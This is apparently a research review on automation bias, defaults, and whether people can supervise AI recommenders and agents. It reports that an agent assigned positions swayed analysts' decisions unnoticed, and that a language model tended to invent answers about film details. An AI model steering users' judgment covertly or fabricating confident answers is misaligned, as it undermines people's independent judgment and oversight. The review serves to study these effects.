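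Time pressure also seems to matter. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults favoured a desired action, such as donating. The defaults had more effect when people had little time to decide, and little or no effect when they had longer. If this holds for recommenders, people should be more likely to accept a video that plays automatically than a holiday suggestion they can think about for a week. Acceptance would then depend partly on how quickly a product makes people decide, which its designers can change.

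### The dispute over publication bias

Journals may be more likely to publish a study in which a default worked than one in which it had no effect. This *publication bias* would inflate any average of published results. In 2022 it became the subject of a dispute about *nudges*, which are changes to how a choice is presented, such as setting a default, that leave every option available.

Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias. The overall estimate fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults according to the summary *How well do nudges work*, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range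 from 0 to 0.43. On that analysis, the data were about equally compatible with an average effect and with none. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the estimate for structural nudges was 0.23, and the data favoured an effect by about three to one.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got overall averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They made an exception for defaults, where they said large and consistent effects might be expected, but their evidence for this is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't independent support.

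Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a more recent reply, addresses what an average near zero means and points out that 91% of the published effects were positive. The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, nudges backfire about as often as they work, so the models imply that researchers left many backfiring nudges unpublished. But the data would look the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. Even in the models behind the near-zero averages, the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

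Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies on defaults and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as these do. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) separately estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58, but from only 14 observations and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. The safest conclusion is that defaults often change what people end up with, that 0.68 is probably too high as a general figure, and that nobody can predict the effect of a particular default without testing it.

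### When people follow bad recommendations

Default experiments rarely show whether people accept defaults too often, because they seldom include a clearly worse option. *Algorithm Overdependence* (Banker and Khetani, 2019) reports five experiments in which consumers followed an algorithm's recommendations even when they were inferior. Banker and Khetani attribute this to a belief that algorithms have more expertise in the domain. They contrast it with earlier evidence of *algorithm aversion*, where people reject an algorithm's superior advice in favour of their own intuition.

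These findings can both be true, because someone who can't tell good advice from bad will sometimes accept bad advice and sometimes reject good advice. An experiment's design also affects which mistake researchers can observe. If they supply only inferior advice, they can't see anyone wrongly reject good advice. A fair test of oversight would mix good and bad recommendations and measure whether people accept the good ones more often than the bad ones.

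If Banker and Khetani are right about the cause, whether people defer to an algorithm or ignore it depends on who they think knows more. A shopper might defer to an algorithm about laptops but ignore it about a present for a sister. Experience should correct these beliefs when mistakes are visible, as when a navigation app sends a driver into a closed road, but mistakes about taste are rarely visible. Trust in the recommender's motives should also affect how much people defer, as it does with defaults.

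Deferring to a recommendation is often sensible. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen, Wu and Zhong in which people choosing between gambles tended to follow a recommendation system and made better and faster decisions when they had one.

### An experiment on judging the recommender

Supervising a recommender requires judging both the system and its individual suggestions. Schleef's experiment tested both kinds of judgment in 284 participants in the United States. It is the closest existing test of whether ordinary users can tell that a recommender partly serves someone else's interests.

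Each participant first named the guaranteed amount they would value as much as a coin flip for $10 or nothing. Schleef converted the answer into a number *ω*, which is zero for risk-neutral people (who answer $5), positive for cautious people (who answer less) and negative for risk-lovers (who answer more).

Participants then chose from lists of lotteries, each with stated chances of paying $10, $5 or nothing. In each round, one of two algorithms ranked 20 lotteries and showed the top ten in order. Participants did ten rounds with each algorithm. The screen displayed "Algorithm 1" or "Algorithm 2", and participants knew that different algorithms selected and ordered the lists, but they had to work out any other difference from experience.

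One algorithm considered only the participant's benefit. It scored each lottery by its expected utility:

*I* = Σ *p* · *c*^(1 − *ω*) / (1 − *ω*)

Here *c* is a possible payout, *p* is its probability, and the sum covers the three payouts. For a cautious person, *ω* makes the second $5 count for less than the first, so safe lotteries score relatively well.

The other algorithm also considered the interests of a platform that has to pay for the prizes. With equal weight on the two sides, its score was

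*I′* = (*CE*/10)^(1 − *ω*) − *EV*/10

*CE* is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the participant would value as much as the lottery. *EV* is the lottery's expected value, or average payout, which is also its average cost to the platform. The first term is the participant's benefit and the second is the platform's cost, each divided by what it would be for a guaranteed $10. The platform algorithm therefore promotes lotteries that people like but are cheap to provide.

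The table applies both formulas to two invented lotteries and a cautious participant with *ω* = 0.5.

| | Safe lottery | Risky lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of $10 / $5 / $0 | 0% / 100% / 0% | 50% / 40% / 10% |
| Average payout | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| Worth to this participant | $5.00 | $6.13 |
| Platform's score | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Ranked first by | Platform algorithm | Participant's algorithm |

The risky lottery is better for this participant, but the platform algorithm puts the safe one first because it costs $2 less. The bias is hard to spot because a cautious person has good reason to like a safe one.

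Participants chose the top lottery 44.6% of the time when the algorithm served only them, and 21.3% of the time with the platform algorithm. With the platform algorithm they also went about two places further down the list on average, but still ended up with lotteries whose average payout was $0.70 lower. Adjusted for their attitudes to risk, the loss was worth $0.57 a round, and it was largest for people who were close to risk neutral.

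Schleef interprets the move down the list as adaptation to the worse algorithm, but participants could have made the same choices without noticing anything about the algorithms. Someone who ignored the order and looked for the best lottery would choose the top one more often when the algorithm had put the best lottery there. Participants also took about 18 seconds per choice with either algorithm, so they didn't learn to rely on the better list and decide faster. Even participants who compared carefully could lose out, because the platform algorithm could leave their best lottery out of the ten on the screen.

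After these 20 rounds, Schleef gave each participant $1 to spend on influencing which algorithm they would get for ten more rounds. A 50–50 chance was free, and each percentage point away from it cost two cents. Participants bid an average of $0.14 for the algorithm that served only them, enough to raise its chance to 57%. Since the labels didn't reveal which algorithm was which, the positive average suggests at least some people had sensed the difference.

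Individual bids, however, had little relation to how much the better algorithm was worth to the bidder. Together, participants' risk preferences, their gains from the better algorithm, any time it saved them and the order in which they encountered the two algorithms explained about 3% of the variation in bids, which could easily be due to chance. The most risk-loving group bid the most, almost $0.40 on average, although the better algorithm was worth more to people who were close to risk-neutral. The most risk-loving group was also the smallest, so its average bid is uncertain.

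The bids are also a poor measure of how many participants could identify the biased recommender. Moving from a 50% chance of getting the better algorithm to certainty cost the full $1, so it paid off only if that algorithm was worth at least $2 more than the other. It never was, at any level of risk preference, so a bid of zero maximised everyone's earnings, although someone who found the platform's lists more tiring might reasonably have paid a little. A participant who knew which algorithm was better and did the arithmetic would have bid nothing, as would one who noticed no difference. The bids do show that those who paid did not pay in proportion to their benefit.

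Schleef concludes that simply letting consumers choose between recommendation algorithms may not protect them. Real shopping is probably harder than this task, because prices and features also vary and nobody tells shoppers how likely they are to be satisfied. But people use real recommenders for far longer than ten rounds. Schleef cites an experiment by Fong, Natan and Pantle in which consumers learned about a ranking algorithm after it changed, though nobody told them it had. Longer experience might therefore make people better judges of a recommender as well as more complacent.

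### When an agent makes the choice

When an AI agent acts for its user, its recommendation takes effect without the user separately accepting it. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) compared what such agents choose with what people choose for themselves. They measured *distinctiveness* (how unpopular the chosen items are with everyone else) and *diversity* (how varied one person's choices are).

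Matz and colleagues' first study used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans had followed. OpenAI's GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that the same person followed. As a generic agent, it had no information about the person. As a personalised agent, it had their age, gender, some of the other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared both agents' choices with random picks from the same pairs.

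In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150. Agents running on the newer GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items for each person. The personalised agents worked from a summary of the person's past conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the agents' choices differed from the human baseline. The last column shows variety, measured by the personalities of the pages' followers in the first study and by differences between the items' descriptions in the second.

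| Study and agent | Distinctiveness | Variety of categories | Other variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages, generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Facebook pages, personalised | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts, generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Films, books and podcasts, personalised | +0.74 | No clear difference | −0.18 |

The Facebook effects are small. The second study compares the agents with fresh human choices. The generic agent picked much more popular titles than people did, but a slightly wider mix. The personalised agent picked less popular titles than people did, but a somewhat narrower mix. So agents can reduce either distinctiveness or diversity, but neither agent in this study reduced both.

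The agent's design mattered a lot. When an agent worked from the person's earlier picks in the same catalogue and chose one item at a time, its choices were about 1.4 standard deviations less varied by category than the person's own. This design most resembles a streaming service that keeps choosing the next item from someone's history. Most of the personalised agents also did not give more varied selections to people whose own choices were unusually varied.

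Changing only the order of the catalogue had much less effect. Some participants saw the items in random order, some in an order meant for a general audience and some in an order personalised by ChatGPT. Their choices were equally varied in all three conditions, and only slightly less distinctive with the personalised order than with the random one. People may still have favoured items near the top, which these measures might miss. But when they could see everything and had to build a list themselves, ranking did not narrow their choices the way some agents did.

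Participants in this study could not reject an agent's selection, so it measures what would happen if people accepted everything and provides little evidence of how often they would. It also can't show whether a narrower selection is worse, since someone who wants ten thrillers may be happy to get them.

AI agents can also be swayed by defaults and persuasion. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 language models and 30 people choose between the same pairs of products in a simulated online shop. Viewing order changed people's choices by about 4 percentage points, and labels such as "best seller" changed them by about 10. Across the order, rating, price and label tests, some models' choices shifted by more than 90 points. Newer models may be steadier than these 2025 ones, but a shopper who delegates to escape a website's nudges may end up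 with an agent that follows them more closely than the shopper would. To catch this, the shopper would have to look at the options the agent passed over.

### Acceptance over months and years

All these experiments measure acceptance over a short period, usually a single session. The worry about everyday delegation is that acceptance grows with use. Random assignment within a session can't detect this growth, because people in both groups have already received recommendations for years. If those years made everyone more compliant, the difference between the groups would be the same.

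Jachimowicz and colleagues compared default effects in studies published in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, and found no reliable trend. This counts weakly against the idea that living with recommender systems makes people more passive, but the studies covered different choices and populations, and the search for them ended in 2017.

The effects of repeated nudges can continue after the nudges stop. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on self-regulation, the effect of home energy reports fades by only 10 to 20% a year after households stop receiving them, which is consistent with the reports having formed habits. The review notes that such habits are tied to the settings where people formed them. To show a broader change in a person, researchers would need to find that the behaviour both persists and appears in settings where the person never practised it.

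Researchers could run the same test on recommenders by randomly assigning people to spend several months with or without automatic playlists and route suggestions, then giving everyone good and bad advice from the music service and an unfamiliar shopping agent. If people who had used the recommenders accepted more of the shopping agent's bad advice, everyday delegation would have created a general habit of deferring. If they accepted more bad advice only from the music service, the habit would be limited to that service. If they became better at rejecting the music service's bad suggestions, using it would have taught them something about supervising it.

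## Experiments on noticing wrong AI advice

Seeded-error tests, in which some recommendations are deliberately wrong, can show whether people check a recommendation before accepting it, which experiments on defaults can't. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran such tests in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and most later experiments use a similar design.

Mosier and Skitka named the two forms of automation bias. A writer who accepts a spell-checker's wrong correction makes an *error of commission*, and one who overlooks a typo that the spell-checker didn't underline makes an *error of omission*.

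In a laboratory flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, some students had only ordinary instruments, while others also had an automated aid that was usually right. The students with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events the aid didn't report, and they followed its instructions even when these contradicted their training and instruments that were always accurate. In another simulator study, every professional pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine to idle.

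In a 2010 synthesis of such experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention, and found that expertise gave little protection against either. Pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots did, but both groups showed complacency. When a tool for predicting collisions failed near the end of a simulation, far fewer experienced air-traffic controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked by hand. Having a second crew member didn't help. Training had mixed results. One programme reduced errors of commission but not of omission, while another reduced errors of omission among student pilots.

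If the problem is attention, it makes sense that expertise helps so little. Parasuraman and Manzey also report that complacency fell sharply when a machine's reliability varied over time, but did not fall with practice. Complacency was most common when people were doing other tasks at the same time. Much everyday use of recommenders is similar, since people follow a route while driving or hear a playlist while cooking, though the listener has no instruments to check, as a pilot does.

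### Radiologists and physicians

Medical researchers have run the same kind of test with AI. Sánchez (2026) reviews this work in *Augmentation or erosion?* and singles out a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but actually written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

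| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the advice was wrong. The drop is measured against their scores with correct advice, which may itself have raised those scores, so it probably overstates how much wrong advice hurt accuracy compared with reading the images unaided.

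Errors of omission also occur in medicine. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an older comparison of 50 professional readers, in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers is a very small sample, but the result is plausible because the best readers are the ones who would have found difficult cancers without help, so their detection rate can fall the most.

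Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent this. In a randomized trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy programme worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of them, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped at all.

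Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Doctors who follow bad AI advice may therefore be deferring to it as people do to a confident colleague, and the habit need not have come from using AI.

### Saying "I don't know"

Five experiments from July 2026 come closer to everyday use. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, because following good advice is sensible. Such details rarely appear in online text, and the model tended to invent an answer. The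 three stronger models they tried got most of the questions right, but all three failed on the hardest one.

Each participant received six questions and could decline to answer any of them. Only some participants had access to the AI. In Study 1a they could query the live model. From Study 1b onwards the researchers used recorded answers from the model, because the live model had failed on about a tenth of requests. In Study 4 the advice appeared without participants asking for it. Studies 2 to 4 paid some participants for accuracy, adding ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten cents for a wrong one, while "I don't know" earned nothing.

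| Study | Paid for accuracy? | "Don't know", without AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

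Access to the AI almost eliminated "don't know" answers in every study. This isn't necessarily a failure, since access to a good encyclopedia would also reduce them. The fall in accuracy is more worrying. Across the unpaid conditions, people got 27.5% of answers right without the AI and 9.2% with it. If people had relied on the AI only for questions they couldn't answer themselves, its wrong answers wouldn't have lowered their accuracy. Some people must therefore have abandoned an answer they knew or could have worked out.

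People with the AI were also much more confident. Study 2 asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 29.6 for people on their own and 75.9 for people with the AI. This is directly relevant to oversight, which partly depends on recognising when one doesn't know something.

Payment partly reversed these effects. In Study 2, paid people asked for the AI's advice on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for unpaid people, and they got more right. They did not say "I don't know" significantly more often, perhaps because the researchers had explained the payment only once, at the start. In Study 3, the researchers reminded people of the payment at every question, and "don't know" answers among people with the AI rose from 2% to 8%. Even when paid, people with the AI got only a little over half as many answers right as people without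 it. At the average rates in Study 3, someone answering six questions for money would lose about 3 cents without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changed people's willingness to use their judgement, not their ability to do so. The payment results support this, since an offer of ten cents could make people more cautious but would not restore a lost skill.

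The setting is fairly close to ordinary life because the questions were trivial, the participants were not experts, and Study 4 resembles a search engine that puts an AI summary above the results. But participants had only six questions to discover that the AI was unreliable, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone checked its answers elsewhere. Someone who had used the same chatbot for a year might trust it less, or might have stopped checking its answers.

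Earlier in 2026, Shaw and Nave introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for a similar pattern. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied an AI's accuracy over a series of experiments. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the effect. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people declined to answer.

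Like the experiments on defaults, all these studies measure an immediate response. They don't test whether people judge worse once the AI is removed, or whether past use made anyone more deferential. They support the second step of the four-step claim but provide no evidence for the third, that unaided skill declines.

### When neither answer is wrong

Many everyday recommendations concern choices with no correct answer. An experiment by the AI company Anthropic tested whether an AI agent can make such choices in place of the people who are supposed to make them. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

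*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate whether an advisory service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended extending or ending the service. Along the way they made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. For each decision and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, and participants didn't know about the coin flips.

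On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

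The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 points, which could have been due to chance. But the agent may have largely determined the outcome by then. In an exploratory analysis, its randomly assigned positions on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

Few participants acknowledged the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026) infers in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. These results resemble the pilots' interviews and an experiment that The Transmitter describes,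 in which estate agents and students received property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

It isn't obvious whether the analysts were failing as supervisors. Both options were defensible, so a reviewer looking for mistakes would have found none, and an analyst with no opinion loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. Those who switched sides may have heard a good argument, but they would probably have heard an equally good one for the other option if the coin had landed differently. The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

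Working with the agent also had clear benefits. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. An employer could reasonably prefer the analysts who used the agent, even though they let it make most of their judgement calls.

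Some details of the study make the 86% hard to generalise. The researchers had instructed the agent to take sides, the participants were new to farming data, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. However, agents can favour some options without being instructed to. KIberblick reports that, in a separate check, an agent with no assigned positions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts used that agent, their reports could agree without the analysts having reached the same view independently.

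Of the professional experiments, this one most resembles a choice about taste. A viewer choosing between two decent films is in a similar position to an analyst choosing between two decent measures of yield, and might also remember the choice as their own. The analyst's choice matters more, though, and other people rely on the analyst's signature as proof of independent judgement.

### Following a system that is usually right

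The main criticism of these experiments is that their advice is wrong far more often than real advice. Suppose someone answers 80% of questions correctly alone and has an AI that answers 95% correctly. If they always follow the AI, they make 50 mistakes in 1,000 questions instead of 200. In a test with deliberately planted errors, they would catch none of them and seem very poor at supervising the AI, even though always following it was the best simple policy available to them.

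The mammography experiment shows how much the AI's error rate matters. If the advice were wrong on 30% of cases, about 62% of the inexperienced radiologists' ratings would be correct overall. If it were wrong on only 5% and they behaved the same way, about 77% would be correct. Sánchez makes the same criticism, saying the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

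Trials of real systems have found benefits. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. These gains came even though some readers may have followed wrong prompts.

The criticism supports relying on AI more than it shows that people supervise it well. Rarer errors would probably make people more complacent, so someone who sees one error in a thousand might be less likely to catch it than a radiologist who sees 12 in 40. The artificial error rate would then make the number of missed errors look too high, but the chance of missing any given error look too low. Neither the film questions nor the mammography experiment can settle this, because neither varied the error rate over a long period.

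People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good AI advice. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Access to the tool did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode its confident predictions. In another trial, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from the model.

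These doctors apparently couldn't tell good advice from bad, though they weren't too deferential. Sánchez suggests that mammography tools fare better than chatbots because a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, while checking a written diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. If that is right, everyday users should supervise AI best when they can check its work at a glance, as with a drafted reply, and worst when checking means repeating the work, as when a shopping agent has compared 40 washing machines.

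### What reduces the bias, and at what cost

Incentives are the remedy with the most evidence in these experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues connect their results to earlier work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people over-relied on automation less when they were accountable for their accuracy. But people responded to payment partly by consulting the AI less, which raised their scores because this AI was nearly always wrong. Consulting a good AI less could lower them. Everyday choices, such as picking a playlist, also offer few ways to add such incentives because people aren't held accountable for them.

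Another remedy is to make people answer before they see the advice. This is one form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that people have to think before accepting a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several versions in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations alone did. The benefits were larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which gives companies that compete for users a reason not to adopt them.

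Herdagdelen and colleagues also propose that agents ask for the user's view first, or present the best case for each option. Their results suggest that asking first would help only partly. Analysts who had already taken a side still abandoned it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Participants overall followed the agent more often than that, but analysts who arrive with an opinion may differ from those who don't, so the comparison doesn't test whether asking first helps. Forming a view first would also use up some of the 25 minutes that the agent saved.

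Explanations seem to be a weaker safeguard. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase people's trust without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. The analysts' agent explained itself fluently, and many of the analysts repeated its explanation.

People may already be more cautious about letting AI act for them than about consulting it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers' responses to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work, then asked which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants refused to consult any of the advisers in 12% of choices and refused to let any of them act on their behalf in 38%. The tasks were hypothetical, so people might choose differently in practice.

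This kind of caution takes the least effort when people apply it selectively. A driver can guess the best route before opening the navigation app, which takes a few seconds and makes an odd suggestion easier to notice. Doing the same with a playlist would mean choosing the songs, which is the work the listener wanted to avoid.

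## Experiments that take the AI away

Someone who copies a chatbot's correct answer to 5/6 − 1/3 gets the same mark as someone who works it out. A score achieved with AI reflects both the person and the AI, so it can improve while the person's own skill grows, shrinks or stays the same. A withdrawal test measures the person's own skill. In the randomized version, some people work with AI and others without it, and then everyone answers the same questions unaided.

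If the AI group does worse once the AI is removed, its members may not have lost any skill. The comparison group has been practising and may have improved more, in which case the AI group's problem is failure to learn rather than deskilling. Few withdrawal experiments measure people's earlier skill well enough to tell the two apart. Most also last only minutes to weeks, a short time to lose a skill that took years to build.

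### Ten minutes of help with fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost it for the last three. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The control group did all 15 without help. Participants in both groups could skip problems, and they saw the correct solution after a wrong answer. They knew that their pay didn't depend on their answers.

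The second experiment repeated this with 667 people. The third gave 201 people reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American college-entrance test. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes, and the AI was available for roughly ten of those minutes.

In the fraction experiments, people with the AI solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group, but once the AI was gone, they solved fewer and skipped more. The table shows results for the last three questions in each experiment, after Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or couldn't do easy problems.

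| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance. The other differences are statistically significant.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short pretest without AI, and the researchers excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, which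 is the more believable figure for fractions.

### Lost skill, lost effort or contrast

The AI group may have missed some useful practice, become less willing to try, or found unaided work more tiresome after the AI had done it for them. Ten minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions.

Missed practice probably played a part. One of the three final problems in the second experiment, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also been a practice problem. The control group had worked on it themselves, while many people in the AI group had probably just asked for the answer. In a survey afterwards, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

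People who had asked for answers also scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the pretest, while the control group scored 1 point higher. The drop may reflect deskilling, but two of the three final problems were harder than the one-step problems in the pretest, and practice may have prepared the control group for them. People also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, although their pretest scores were similar.

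Reduced effort could explain up to about half of the gap. Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as wrong, and in each experiment the difference in skipping between the groups was roughly half the difference in solving. They interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence, but participants lost nothing by skipping, whereas a driver who gets lost has a strong reason to keep trying. In the second and third experiments, the researchers also encouraged the control group, but not the AI group, to take their time, which may account for some of the difference in effort.

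Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. They also gave the control group a sidebar and then removed it, to try to rule out a simpler reaction to losing the sidebar. In the second experiment, the control group's sidebar held worked examples participants had already seen. Losing those is very different from losing an AI that solves the problems, so the control doesn't rule out a contrast effect, in which problems feel harder because the earlier ones took less effort. A better control might give people very easy problems before the hard ones. If those people also gave up more often, the AI would not be the cause.

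The explanations differ in how long the harm should last. A contrast effect might wear off by the next day, while the harm from missed practice would remain. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't tell which happened. Even a temporary loss of persistence could matter for supervision, because checking is often tedious. For example, someone who is still able to add up a bill will miss a mistake in it if they don't bother to do so.

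### School students with a chatbot or a tutor

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a longer experiment in real lessons. It took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised as usual, some had an open chatbot that would give them the answers, and some had a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answers.

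Students who practised with the open chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who practised without AI, and those with the tutor solved 127% more. All three groups then took an exam without AI. The open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI. These are relative differences, so if the group without AI had averaged 60 marks, the open-chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

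The students were still learning these topics, so their lower exam scores show a failure to learn, not deskilling. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, also points out that the experiment covered particular mathematics problems and one generation of AI, and did not measure the effects of years of use.

The tutor prevented the harm, but although its users did far better in practice, they did not do measurably better in the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both tools were teaching mathematics very well. Students also misjudged their progress. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reports that those who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. They may therefore not look for help when the AI goes wrong.

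The finding that the AI tutor did no harm depends partly on someone other than the student choosing the tool. A teacher can have a class use the tutor, but a student at home can close it and open a chatbot that gives the answer.

### Programmers and the skill of finding errors

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested the skills people need to supervise AI-written code. Anthropic ran the trial with 52 participants, mostly freelance or professional developers hired through a crowd-work platform. All of them knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. The researchers prompted half of them to use a chatbot running GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution.

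Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the concepts, could read code and could find errors in it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, partly because they expect that skill to matter less as AI writes more of it.

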